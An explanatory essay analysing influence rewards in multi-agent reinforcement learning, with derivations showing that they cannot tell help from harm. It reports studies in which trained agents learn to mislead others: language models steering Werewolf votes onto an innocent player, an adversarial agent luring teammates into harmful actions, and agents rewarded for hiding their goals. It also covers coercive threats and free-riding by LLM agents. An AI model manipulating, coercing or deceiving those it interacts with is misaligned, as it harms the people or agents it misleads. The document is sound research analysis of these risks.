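# Why rewards for influencing other agents can incentivize manipulation and coercion

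## How agents are rewarded for influencing one another

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, an influence reward is extra reward that one agent receives in proportion to how much its action changes another agent's choice of action. The agent that earns it is the influencer, and the agent whose behaviour changes is the influencee. Researchers devised the reward to get self-interested agents to coordinate, but they noticed from the start that an agent can change another's behaviour without doing it any good. Coercion gets an agent to comply by threatening or imposing penalties, or by removing its acceptable alternatives. Manipulation steers an agent by deceiving it or bypassing its reasoning, often covertly. Both can change which action an agent chooses, so in principle both can earn the reward.

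In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy gives the probability of each available action for each observation. After each step, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more probable. The algorithm is designed to maximize total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

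Reward is extrinsic if it comes from the task itself, such as a point for each apple, and intrinsic if it comes from somewhere else. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) describes intrinsic motivations as principles that generate behaviour from an agent's interaction with its surroundings, without reference to an outside task. A common example is curiosity, where the agent gets a bonus for encountering things it predicted badly. The influence reward is also intrinsic, but it depends on how other agents respond.

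### Self-interested learners in Cleanup and Harvest

The first tests of the reward used two simple video games in which self-interested learners do badly. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. Each game is a social dilemma because the group does better when everyone cooperates than when nobody does, but an individual can gain by letting others do the cleaning or limit their harvesting.

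In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) put five agents in each game, with every agent learning only from its own reward. The agents failed to reach a good collective outcome in either game. One difficulty is that several agents have to start cooperating at once, since an agent that cleans alone mostly benefits free-riders. The other is that taking an apple brings an immediate reward, while the damage from taking too many appears much later, and learning algorithms are poor at connecting the two.

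The failure has persisted. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained independent learners with a different algorithm and found that they rarely cleaned the river. Language models do better but still don't solve the problem. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in teams of five agents on versions of both games with hidden rules to discover. In nearly every team, fewer agents did the cleaning as trials went on, and every team ate its orchard bare before a trial ended. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The hidden rules make these games harder than the originals, but confusion about the rules does not explain that note, which describes ordinary free-riding.

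Before the influence reward, the usual remedy was to make each agent's reward depend on how the others were doing. Hughes and colleagues subtracted reward from an agent whenever it earned more or less than its peers. This helped, but it required every agent to see a running total of everyone else's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues object that this information is rarely available outside simulation, because people cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and rival makers of self-driving cars have no reason to share their cars' objectives with each other.

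### The reward, term by term

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a reward that requires no view of anyone else's. At each time step the influencer receives

r = αe + βc

where e is the extrinsic reward, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the designer sets. The weights amount to an exchange rate between influence and apples. In one of their Harvest experiments the best-performing β was 2.521, so with α at 1 a unit of influence was worth about two and a half apples. In another Harvest experiment it was 0.224. Jaques and colleagues also phased the influence term in gradually as training went on.

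The only difficult step is computing c, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the influencer has two actions, left and right, and picks each with probability ½. The influencee sees the influencer's choice and always copies it.

The influencer takes action x, and the influencee takes action y in situation s, which includes the influencee's memory of earlier steps. The computation begins with p(y | x, s), the influencee's policy given the influencer's action. In this example, the influencer has just gone left, and the policy assigns probability 1 to left and 0 to right.

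The next step is to consider the counterfactual actions, which the influencer could have taken but did not. The situation and memory stay the same, and only the influencer's action, x, changes. If the influencer had gone right, the influencee would have gone right with probability 1.

Averaging the influencee's policy over all the influencer's options, each weighted by the probability that the influencer would have picked it, gives the influencee's marginal policy:

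p(y | s) = Σ p(y | x′, s) p(x′ | s), summed over every possible action x′

In the example, the marginal probability of left is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and the probability of right is also ½. Jaques and colleagues describe this marginal policy as the one the influencee would have if it did not consider the influencer. That description is slightly imprecise, because an agent that had never been able to see the influencer might have learned to act quite differently. The marginal policy is how someone who does not know what the influencer just did would forecast the influencee's actual behaviour.

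The last ingredient is a measure of how far the conditional policy lies from the marginal one, and the standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same actions,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

In words: for each action, take the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q, take the logarithm, and average the results using P's probabilities. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, positive otherwise, and generally different if P and Q swap places. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. (Natural logarithms rescale every value by the same factor, which β can absorb.)

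For the influencee that always follows, left has probability 1 under P and ½ under Q, so D = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. The action right has probability 0 under P and adds nothing to the sum. D would also be 1 bit if the influencer had gone right, so the influencer receives 1 bit of influence reward at every step.

An influencee that ignores the influencer has the same policy whatever the influencer does, so the reward is 0. The formula disproportionately rewards near-complete control. If the influencee follows three times out of four, the divergence is ¾ × log₂(1.5) + ¼ × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits, which is less than a fifth of the maximum. Going from three times out of four to every time adds the rest.

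With several influencees, the influencer's reward is the sum of the divergences:

c = Σ D( p(y | x, s) ‖ p(y | s) ), summed over the other agents

In a five-agent game, an agent with four obedient followers would receive 4 bits of reward per step. Jaques and colleagues also tried other measures of distance between policies and found that the choice of measure made little difference.

### Why the average reward equals mutual information

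The same quantity can also be described in terms of entropy, which explains why anyone expected it to produce coordination. Entropy measures how uncertain a random outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is the number of bits by which one variable's entropy drops once another is known. It is zero when the two variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either.

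In the left-right case, an onlooker who doesn't know the influencer's choice has 1 bit of uncertainty about the influencee's action. Learning that choice removes all of the uncertainty, so the mutual information between the two actions is 1 bit, equal to the reward.

The match holds in general, and the proof takes three lines. Fix the situation s and leave it out of the notation. The average reward from one influencee weights each divergence by the probability of the influencer's action:

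Σ p(x) D( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ), summed over x

Writing out the divergence turns this into

Σ p(x) p(y | x) log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ], summed over x and y

The product p(x) p(y | x) is the joint probability p(x, y). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(x) then gives

Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

which is the definition of mutual information. The fraction compares how often two actions occur together with how often they would coincide if the agents acted independently. Over many steps of play, then, the influence reward averages out to the mutual information between the two agents' actions, provided the marginal policy weights the counterfactual actions by the influencer's own probabilities.

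Jaques and colleagues reward the divergence for the action actually taken rather than the average, on the grounds that an agent learns more easily which of its actions carry influence when each one gets its own score. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it cannot show which agent is influencing which. The divergence in c runs from influencer to influencee, because the calculation intervenes on the influencer's action and holds the rest fixed. They add that whether a trained policy approximates maximal mutual information depends on how learning unfolds. They present the result as a social form of empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its own future.

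### The appeal of the reward, and its authors' warning

Rewarding agents for influencing one another may encourage cooperation because coordination requires influence. Two agents carrying an object together, for example, must each respond to what the other does, so their actions must share information. Rewarding shared information may therefore lead agents to coordinated behaviour that their own extrinsic rewards would never have produced. Agents can also influence one another without coordinating, but the reward is still a reasonable way to nudge learners that otherwise get stuck.

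In one Cleanup run, the group's only influencer gained influence by being informative, as hoped. It learned to move only when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise. Another agent that could not see the apple could therefore treat the influencer's movement as a sign that food had appeared, and it changed its policy accordingly.

The practical attraction was privacy. Computing c takes knowledge of how the influencee acts and none of what it wants. In the first version this was only half an advantage, because the training program read the influencee's policy directly out of its neural network, which is hardly less intrusive than reading its rewards. That version also needed a fixed order of play, with influencers moving first and never being influenced themselves. A later version in the same work dropped both requirements. Each agent trained an internal model to predict the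 others' next actions from what it could see, then used that model to estimate how they would have responded to its counterfactual actions. Because the predictions were better for agents in view, an influencer earned reward only for influencing agents it could see. (Jaques and colleagues also tested rewards for influence through messages.)

Mohamed and colleagues identify a drawback of this privacy. The influence reward treats influence itself as the social signal and does not include the influencee's outcome. In their own method, each agent estimates how well the others are doing by applying a model of its own reward to what it sees happen to them. Shah and colleagues also describe the influence reward as rewarding an agent for its causal effect on others' actions "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets."

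Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way," and that whether the influence reward always leads to cooperation may depend on the environment, the task and the balance between the environmental reward e and the influence reward c. They reported that the influence reward increased cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest. But both games gave every agent an obvious means of hostile influence, a beam that took 1 point from the agent that fired it and 50 from the agent it hit.

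More recent work has used a similar reward to encourage influence toward a chosen outcome. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained language models on games of hidden roles. In one experiment, based on the game Avalon, the other players voted on a proposal, read the trained model's message and voted again. The reward depended on whether the second vote went the intended way, with an additional amount for the shift between the two votes. The first vote served as the counterfactual in the influence reward, except that the players actually cast it.

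In a second experiment, based on One Night Werewolf, the trained model played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf escapes. It earned reward for drawing the other players' votes to an innocent player it chose. Training made all five models better at this, some only slightly, and the werewolf's side won more often with each of them. So a reward for influencing other agents' decisions can teach a model to mislead them. Here, though, the rules of the game and the designers' reward both called for misdirection. The influence reward doesn't specify a direction, so the kind of influence the agent uses depends on what it learns.

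## Why the influence reward cannot tell help from harm

The influence reward depends on the influencee's policy, p(y | x, s), and on the probabilities p(x | s) with which the influencer picks its actions. Neither contains the influencee's payoff, so the formula does not include the sign of influence, which is positive if the influence makes the influencee better off and negative if it makes the influencee worse off.

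The influencee's policy can be represented as a table in which each row gives the probabilities of its responses to one of the influencer's possible actions. If two situations have the same table and the influencer chooses its actions with the same probabilities in both, the divergences and the reward are also the same, even if the responses are worth more to the influencee in one situation than in the other.

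An obvious objection is that the influencee is a learner too, so its payoffs shape its policy and leave some trace in the table. If it changes course when the influencer moves, presumably changing course pays. That's true, but it only reveals which response is best given what the influencer has already done. Let u(x, y) be the influencee's payoff, and subtract a penalty k(x) that depends on the influencer's action alone:

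u′(x, y) = u(x, y) − k(x)

For any given x, every response loses the same amount. The ranking of the responses stays the same, and so do the gaps between them, so an influencee that picks the best response has no reason to switch. The table is unchanged and the influencer earns exactly what it earned before, but the influencee is poorer by k(x), which can be as large as one likes. (This holds for a single step. In a longer game the influencee might learn to keep away from an influencer that costs it a lot, and that would change the table, but only if it has somewhere else to go.)

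### An illustration with two gates

Suppose an influencee wants to get through a wall with two gates. In the opening case, both gates are shut by default. The influencer opens one at random, and the influencee walks through and gains 1 instead of 0. In the toll case, both gates are open by default, and the influencee would gain 1 by walking through either. The influencer shuts one at random and charges a toll of 0.5 at the other. The influencee still goes through, since the remaining 0.5 is better than nothing.

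| | Opening case | Toll case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influencee's response | takes the open gate | takes the open gate |
| Influence reward | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Influencee's payoff if the influencer does nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Influencee's actual payoff | 1 | 0.5 |
| Change | +1 | −0.5 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the influencee that always copies left or right, with a marginal probability of ½ for each gate. (The choice of gate has to be random. An influencer that always opened the left gate would help just as much and earn nothing.)

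The last row of the table compares the outcome with what would have happened if the influencer had done nothing, whereas the influence reward compares it only with the influencer's other actions. Including doing nothing among those actions would still not give the reward the right sign. Suppose the influencer acts on each gate 40% of the time and does nothing the remaining 20%. In the opening case, doing nothing leaves the influencee standing still, so the marginal probability of the left gate falls to 0.4 and opening it earns log₂(1 ÷ 0.4), or 1.32 bits. In the toll case, an influencee left alone picks either gate with equal probability, so the marginal stays at ½ and the influencer still earns 1 bit.

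The helpful act now earns more because adding the option to do nothing changed how much the influencee's behaviour varies, not because the act helps. A harmful act can earn the same reward. In one such case, the influencee is resting on a spot worth 1, and the influencer floods the spot and opens one gate to a route worth 0.5. If left alone, the influencee would stay where it is. Its table of responses is the same as in the opening case, so the influencer also earns 1.32 bits for flooding it out, while the influencee loses 0.5.

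### Why a different divergence does not help

Jaques and colleagues tried two alternatives to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, both computed from the same conditional and marginal policies. In their first experiment, the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the best result in Cleanup, and pointwise mutual information gave the best result in Harvest. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages how far the two policies lie from their midpoint. Pointwise mutual information is log₂ [ p(y | x, s) / p(y | s) ] for the response the influencee actually made. In the gate example without the do-nothing option, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.31 bits and pointwise mutual information is 1 bit in both the opening and toll cases.

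Pointwise mutual information is negative when the influencee makes a response that the influencer's action had made less likely, such as heading right just after the left gate opened. This can happen whether the action helps or harms the influencee, so a negative value does not indicate harm.

The problem extends to any measure of distance between the two policies that treats actions as interchangeable labels, as all three of these do. If an influencee eats when the influencer goes left and starves when it goes right, swapping "eats" and "starves" throughout the table doesn't change the distances.

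### The trapped companion

Jaques and colleagues built a small game to check that the reward worked as intended. One agent starts trapped in a box. The other can open the box with a special action or eat apples, which never run out. Once an ordinary self-interested learner had settled on a policy, it opened the box in none of its runs. A learner with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and both agents could then eat. In the run they plotted, the influence reward spiked when the box opened. They concluded that the reward encouraged an action with a strong "and in this case, prosocial" effect.

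The result shows that the reward can get an agent to do something its own payoff gives it no reason to do. It is much weaker evidence that the reward favours kindness, because releasing the companion was the only available act that could influence it. Eating apples has no effect on an agent in a box. The agent also lost almost nothing by releasing its companion, since the apples were inexhaustible and the companion would never become a competitor.

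Suppose instead that the companion starts outside and the influencer can lock it in. Locking also changes the companion's behaviour, and the reward for it is larger than the reward for opening if the companion behaves more predictably when trapped than when free, regardless of its welfare. Suppose the influencer operates the door half the time. If the companion heads straight for the apples when free, and tries four moves equally often when trapped, the reward is 0.68 bits for opening the box and 0.42 for locking it. If the companion instead stands still when trapped, and when free chooses equally among four actions, one of which is standing still, the reward is 0.42 bits for opening and 0.68 for locking.

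In the original game, the door opens once and influence spikes once. If the influencer could also lock the box, it could let its companion out, shut it in and let it out again, collecting influence each time. It would collect fewer apples because of the trips to the door, but a large enough β would make up for that. Whether the companion is helped or harmed depends on the baseline used for comparison. It does better than if it had stayed in the box throughout, but worse than if the influencer had let it out and left it alone.

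### How payoffs and weights decide the sign

Since the influence reward is indifferent to sign, something else has to settle it, and the only other term in r = αe + βc is the influencer's own extrinsic reward. Suppose the influencer can choose between a helpful act and a harmful one. It earns more from helping when

α(e_help − e_harm) > β(c_harm − c_help)

If the two acts are equally influential, the right-hand side is zero and the extrinsic reward determines which act is rewarded more. In the gate example, an influencer that keeps the toll receives β for opening gates and 0.5α + β for taking tolls, so taking tolls is rewarded more for any positive α. If each traveller it let through brought it an apple, opening gates would be rewarded more. The influencee's welfare affects this comparison only to the extent that the influencer benefits from it.

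If the harmful act is the more influential one, which act earns more reward also depends on the weights. Suppose helping brings the influencer one more apple than harming does, but harming brings half a unit more influence. With α at 1, helping earns more as long as β is below 2. The Harvest weights of Jaques and colleagues, 0.224 and 2.521, fall on either side of 2, so an agent with the lower weight would earn more by helping and one with the higher weight would earn more by harming. Firing the beam takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from the target, but only the 1 point counts in the firing agent's reward. Leaving aside later consequences, a shot makes up for that point at the higher weight if it produces about 0.4 units of influence. At the lower weight it would have to produce about 4.5, which is a lot to get from one shot.

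*Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, describes the balance between intrinsic and external reward as very hard to tune. The Cleanup and Harvest environments suit the influence reward because even exploited agents do better in them when more agents cooperate. An influencer that pushes the group towards cooperation therefore eventually benefits too.

Shah and colleagues found that the outcome also depended on circumstances under a related objective. They joined two motorized pendulums with an elastic tendon and had each agent maximize its own empowerment, here its control over its pendulum's future angle. Neither agent was rewarded for affecting the other. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright while the tendon held the weaker one back. With the same objective but motors closer in strength, both pendulums could end up upright together.

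The extrinsic reward can also explicitly favor harm. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, placed one hostile agent in a team of cooperating ones. Its reward had the same form as r, a task score plus a weighted influence term, but the task score rose when the team did badly. In a test where ten small robots were supposed to gather in one place, this was the only attack that lured another robot away from the group. It also did more damage than rival attacks in ten of twelve simulated tasks.

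Two findings by Li and colleagues fit the derivation well. In the full attack, the influence term pushed each victim towards a particular harmful action, which a second learning program selected. When they removed this target and rewarded influence in general, the attack got weaker, and they note that a larger change in a victim's actions need not leave it with a worse strategy. An attacker therefore also has to specify the direction of the change. In one task, rewarding mutual information made the attack weaker than having no influence term at all. The victims' policies were fixed, and Li and colleagues explain that the attacker could raise mutual information most easily by matching its own actions to what the victims were going to do anyway.

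### The evidence for harm

There seems to be no published experiment in which the influence reward, without a hostile goal alongside it, left the influencee measurably worse off, though the literature is scattered and one may exist. For now, the case that the reward can favour harm rests on the formula and on examples like the gates, not on observed behaviour.

The closest evidence to measured harm comes from teams with a shared reward. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested two agents in an animal rescue game where they had to choose the same target. The team earned 11 if both chose animal A, 7 for B and 5 for C, and lost 30 for some mismatches. Choosing C together is as coordinated as choosing A together. Two existing methods that maximize mutual information indiscriminately settled on the poorer targets more often than the paper's own method, which raises mutual information in high-scoring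 games and lowers it in low-scoring ones. Under both existing methods, the measured correlation for the poorer targets could even exceed that for A. This shows that, in practice as in theory, mutual information can be high even when the payoff is low. But neither method was the influence reward itself, and because the agents shared one score, neither agent gained at the other's expense.

Cuervo and Alzate (2020) present contrary evidence in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*. They trained groups of ten agents on a game much like Harvest, in which a beam knocks its target out of play for 25 steps. Some groups had a bonus for mutual information between each agent's choices and what its neighbours did next. Over 30 runs of each kind, the groups with the bonus averaged 293 apples per agent against 212 without it, and shared them more equally (0.95 against 0.75 on a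 scale where 1 is perfect equality). Agents with the bonus were in play 82% of the time, against 51% without it. If the bonus pushed agents towards hostile influence, one would expect to see it in this game, because shooting a neighbour out of play has a very visible effect. However, maximizing mutual information also encourages agents to vary their behaviour, as Cuervo and Alzate point out, so some of the gain may have come from better exploration.

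A later comparison found less benefit from the influence reward, but also no harm. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) gave the reward to all five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, these agents did slightly better than ordinary self-interested learners and about as well as agents with a simple curiosity bonus. In Harvest, there was little difference. They trained the agents for at most a million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues took at least 20 million just to phase in the influence reward.

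In *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), two agents moved around a circle. Only one received an extrinsic reward, which depended on which half of the circle the other was in. That agent learned to lead its partner to the correct half when both agents were also rewarded for influencing and for being influenced. It did worse when they were rewarded for influencing but not for being influenced. Fernando and colleagues write that the agent learned to "manipulate/guide" its partner. Their experiment gives no way to tell which word fits, because the partner had no extrinsic reward to lose.

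The lack of observed harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how researchers choose their settings. Jaques and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both searched over many settings and reported the ones that performed best. A value of β at which agents mostly obstructed one another would tend to lower the group's score, so the search would discard it. Jaques and colleagues did show that the advantage held across their five best settings, but those also came from the top of the search. (Cuervo and Alzate report a single weight for their bonus and don't describe a search for it.)

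Group totals can also hide harm to individuals. In some of the Harvest runs of Jaques and colleagues, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's total went up because one fewer agent was harvesting. They excluded those runs, and they also reported that the influence-rewarded groups still scored higher when totals were weighted by equality. That makes it less likely that the gains came from a few agents exploiting the rest, but it doesn't measure how an agent fared when another influenced it. A fairly easy direct test would be to add a lock to the box game, fix several values of β in advance, and count the companion's apples at each one.

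## Gaining influence by being unpredictable

An influencer's average influence reward from one influencee cannot exceed the entropy of the influencer's own actions. An agent that always does the same thing therefore earns no influence reward, however much it helps. An agent can often earn more by becoming harder to predict.

The limit follows from the definition of mutual information as a drop in entropy. Let X be the influencer's action and Y the influencee's, both in a fixed situation s. Then

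I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H stands for entropy and H(X | Y) is what remains of H(X), on average, once someone has seen the influencee's response. Entropy is never negative, so neither is this remainder, and

I(X; Y) ≤ H(X)

With n possible actions, the limit is at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two actions and 2 bits for four. If the influencer is certain to take one action, H(X) is zero. The formula for c also gives zero in that case, because the marginal policy equals the conditional policy and the divergence between them is zero.

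A helper can vary its actions and still earn no reward, because the situation s includes whatever the influencee can see and remember. If the influencer always opens the gate under a green lamp that the influencee can also see, it earns 0 bits even when the lamp is over a different gate every day.

One advantage of the limit is that agents cannot earn the reward by doing nothing. Fernando and colleagues point out that if two agents are rewarded just for behaving alike, both can collect the maximum by standing still. They designed an imitation reward without this flaw, but agents trained on it still settled into very stereotyped patterns, while agents with a mutual-information reward behaved much less stereotypically. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) makes variety an explicit part of the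 objective. It splits the mutual information between agents' actions into the entropy of the actions and how well one agent's action predicts another's. An agent that varies its actions but is ignored by everyone therefore still earns nothing.

### What a dependable helper loses

Suppose that both gates in the earlier example start shut, and the influencer can open either or both. Always opening both is best for the influencee, which can then walk through either gate without checking whether it is open. The table shows what the influencer earns, assuming the influencee always finds an open gate.

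| Influencer's habit | Average reward | Reward for the common action | Reward for the rare action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens both gates every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | none |
| Left 99%, right 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Left 90%, right 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Left 50%, right 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the 90/10 case, opening the right gate earns a reward of log₂(1 ÷ 0.1), or 3.32 bits, and opening the left gate earns log₂(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.15 bits. Both actions are equally useful to the influencee, but opening the right gate earns about 22 times as much because it is rarer. The influencer will therefore learn to open the right gate more often. As it does, the difference in reward shrinks, reaching zero at 50/50. If the influencer began to open the right gate more often than the left, the left would earn more and the policy would move back toward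 50/50.

The extrinsic reward can limit this drift. Suppose the influencer gets one apple fewer for opening the right gate than for opening the left, and opens the right gate with probability q. With α at 1, the two actions give the same total reward when log₂[(1 − q) ÷ q] = 1 ÷ β. At the lower of the two Harvest weights from Jaques and colleagues, 0.224, q is about 4%. At the higher weight, 2.521, q is about 43%, so the influencer would give up an apple on nearly half its turns purely to stay unpredictable.

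### Informative and arbitrary variation

An influencee might be unable to predict the influencer for either of two reasons. The influencer may know something the influencee doesn't, in which case its actions give the influencee new information. Or it may be varying its behaviour for no reason, in which case the influencee has to keep watching just to avoid being caught off guard.

The Cleanup influencer that moved only when it was chasing an apple is an example of the first. Jaques and colleagues describe its movement as a binary code for whether apples were present, and liken it to the waggle dance of bees. In one moment of high influence, an agent that had been cleaning the river could not see the orchard. The influencer could see it and turned away, which signaled to the cleaner that no apples had grown yet. They saw a similar effect in Harvest.

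This is the best evidence that the reward can produce helpful influence without anyone defining "helpful", but I would not rely on it too heavily.

The best-scoring Cleanup setting also had a single influencer, but the influencees earned reward for being influenced, so they had a reason to respond whether or not they got an apple. An agent that spent its time chasing apples or standing still was probably leaving the cleaning to others.

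An influencer can earn just as much by varying its behavior arbitrarily. Suppose the influencee gets 1 for going through an open gate and loses 0.1 if it first checks which gate is open. If the influencer opens the left gate 95% of the time, the influencee averages 0.95 by always going left and 0.9 by checking. It therefore ignores the influencer, whose reward falls to zero. Checking is only worthwhile for the influencee if the influencer opens the less usual gate more than 10% of the time. If the influencer opens each gate half the time, the influencee always checks and the influencer earns the full reward of one bit. The influencee then gets 0.9, whereas it would get 1 if both gates were always open.

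An influencer can also mix noise into a useful signal. Suppose an apple appears out of the influencee's sight 10% of the time, and the influencer moves only when it sees one. If the influencee follows every time, the influencer earns 0.47 bits on average. If the influencer also moves on four out of nine of the occasions when there is no apple, it moves half the time, and one movement in five leads to an apple. Suppose each trip reduces the influencee's reward by 0.1 apples. Following is still worthwhile, so the influencee keeps doing it and the influencer's reward rises to 1 bit. The influencee's average gain falls from 0.09 apples to 0.05.

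These figures depend on whose view is used to calculate the probabilities. An influencee that can't see the apple is uncertain whether the influencer will move, but the influencer is not, because it moves whenever it sees an apple. The basic formula of Jaques and colleagues uses the influencee's view, so the influencer is rewarded for honest signals. In their later version, each agent estimates its influence from what it sees itself. If the agent also weights the counterfactual actions by its own policy given that view, it gets no reward for perfectly reliable signals and is rewarded only for varying its actions arbitrarily.

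### Other choices of counterfactual actions

The influencer is penalized for being dependable because the marginal policy weights each action by how often the influencer takes it. A designer can use fixed weights instead. If left and right each have a weight of one half, an agent that always opens the left gate earns 1 bit each time.

This does not help the agent that opens both gates. Suppose left, right and both each have a weight of one third, and the influencee picks either gate equally often when both are open. The marginal probability of each gate is then ½, the same as when both are open, so opening both still earns 0 bits, while opening only one earns 1 bit.

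Rewarding potential influence removes that difference as well. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) averaged the divergence over uniformly weighted actions to measure how much a robot could affect an object. The result depends on the situation, not on the action the robot chooses, so a robot arm next to an object scores the same whether it pushes the object or moves away. At the gates, the influencer would earn two thirds of a bit for being in a position to open them, whatever it then did. It would have no reason to act randomly and would lose no reward by opening both.

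*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea between agents, basing each agent's bonus on how much the others could influence it. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward tied to the chosen action but drops mutual information. It replaces the action with valid alternatives, predicts what would happen to the agent's teammates over several steps, and averages the differences. An agent can score highly on this measure without varying its behaviour.

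Rewarding potential influence has its own drawback, since an agent can earn the reward by getting into a controlling position and staying there. *Empowerment* takes this further by using the weights that give the highest mutual information, a maximum known as channel capacity. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) calls the calculation a hypothetical probe because it concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does.

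### Schelling on threats that leave something to chance

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) distinguishes games of pure conflict from games in which the players also share some interests. In pure conflict, a player randomizes so that the opponent cannot anticipate its move. When interests overlap, a player more often wants the other side to anticipate its move correctly. In these games, a firm commitment can change what the other side does because it is predictable, but an agent that always kept the same commitment would earn no influence reward for it.

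Randomness is still useful in such games when the only threat is too terrible to carry out. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to capsize a boat and drown everyone in it, including himself. He is more persuasive if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over. Schelling's central point is that the final outcome must be partly outside the threatener's control. In his purest example, a roulette wheel in a box spins once a day, each spin has a known chance of setting off a war, and nobody can stop the wheel until the other side complies.

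He also works out how large the risk should be. Suppose a defender gets 1 if its rival holds back and 0 if the rival advances, while the rival gets 0 for holding back and 1 for advancing. If the defender carries out its threat, the rival gets −X and the defender −Y. A threat that the defender will carry out with probability π deters the rival when

(1 − π) − πX < 0, or π > 1 ÷ (1 + X)

If X is 9, any risk of punishment above one in ten is enough to deter a rival. Suppose Y is 20 and one rival in ten advances anyway, perhaps through a misunderstanding. A threat of certain punishment is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 to the defender, which is worse than making no threat. A threat with a risk of punishment just above one in ten is worth about 0.7.

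Schelling points out that the threatener shares the danger, and that making the threat safer for itself also makes it less frightening to the other side. If the risk starts running at once, as it does with the box, disaster may strike before the other side can comply, so too large a risk defeats the purpose. He also doubts the advice to "keep the enemy guessing" when the threatener can still choose whether to carry out the threat, because the enemy may reasonably guess that it will back down. Seibt (2026), in a commentary for the US Army War College, applies Schelling's idea to the defence of Taiwan and calls it precarious because it relies on the calculations and assumptions of Chinese leaders.

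Schelling's account supports the claim that uncertainty can be coercive, but it fits the influence reward only loosely, because the reward is higher for varying a threat than for maintaining it. If the box is always running and the rival always holds back, the defender has complete control but earns 0 bits, since the rival's behaviour never varies. If the defender instead switched the box on and off at random, and the rival advanced whenever it was off, the defender would earn a full bit.

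### Rewarding agents for revealing or hiding their goals

One way to reward informative variation without rewarding noise is to measure how much an agent's actions reveal about its goal. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice to maximize

E[r] + βI(A; G | S)

where E[r] is her expected task reward, and the second term is the mutual information between her action A and her goal G, given her state S. A positive β rewards her for revealing the goal and a negative β for hiding it. Coin flips unrelated to the goal don't help her to reveal it, and they can obscure it.

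In the first game, Alice had to reach either the top left or the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. With a positive β she headed sideways towards the correct corner from her first move. With a negative β she went straight up for as long as she could and turned only when she had to, which hid her goal without lengthening her route. Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent, Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer to reach it when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to reveal it. (They trained ten Bobs for each Alice and reported the best.)

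In the second game, Alice could take a key that fitted only the correct door, or hide her goal by making a longer trip for a master key that fitted both. When rewarded for hiding, she chose the master key when starting from about half of the possible positions. Bob then reached the door before her, or at the same time, in much less than half of the episodes, compared with nearly all of them when she took the direct route.

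Hidden Alice's move upward shows that predictable actions can conceal information as well as reassure. Her behavior also depends on the designer, who had to decide in advance whether Bob was a friend or a foe and set the sign of β accordingly. Bob's payoff is not in the objective. Strouse and colleagues show that more information means more reward for Bob in the simplest case, where he only has to guess which of two goals is correct. They add that the relationship is more complicated in longer games, and that Bob may not be able to decode everything Alice reveals.

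A later paper, *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), distinguishes leaving an observer uncertain from deliberately giving it false beliefs. Alice's negative β rewards only leaving the observer uncertain. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) covers agents that either convey or conceal information, but assumes that the observer doesn't suspect a trick. A suspicious observer would discount what it saw, and predicting the result would require a game-theoretic model of both the agent and the observer.

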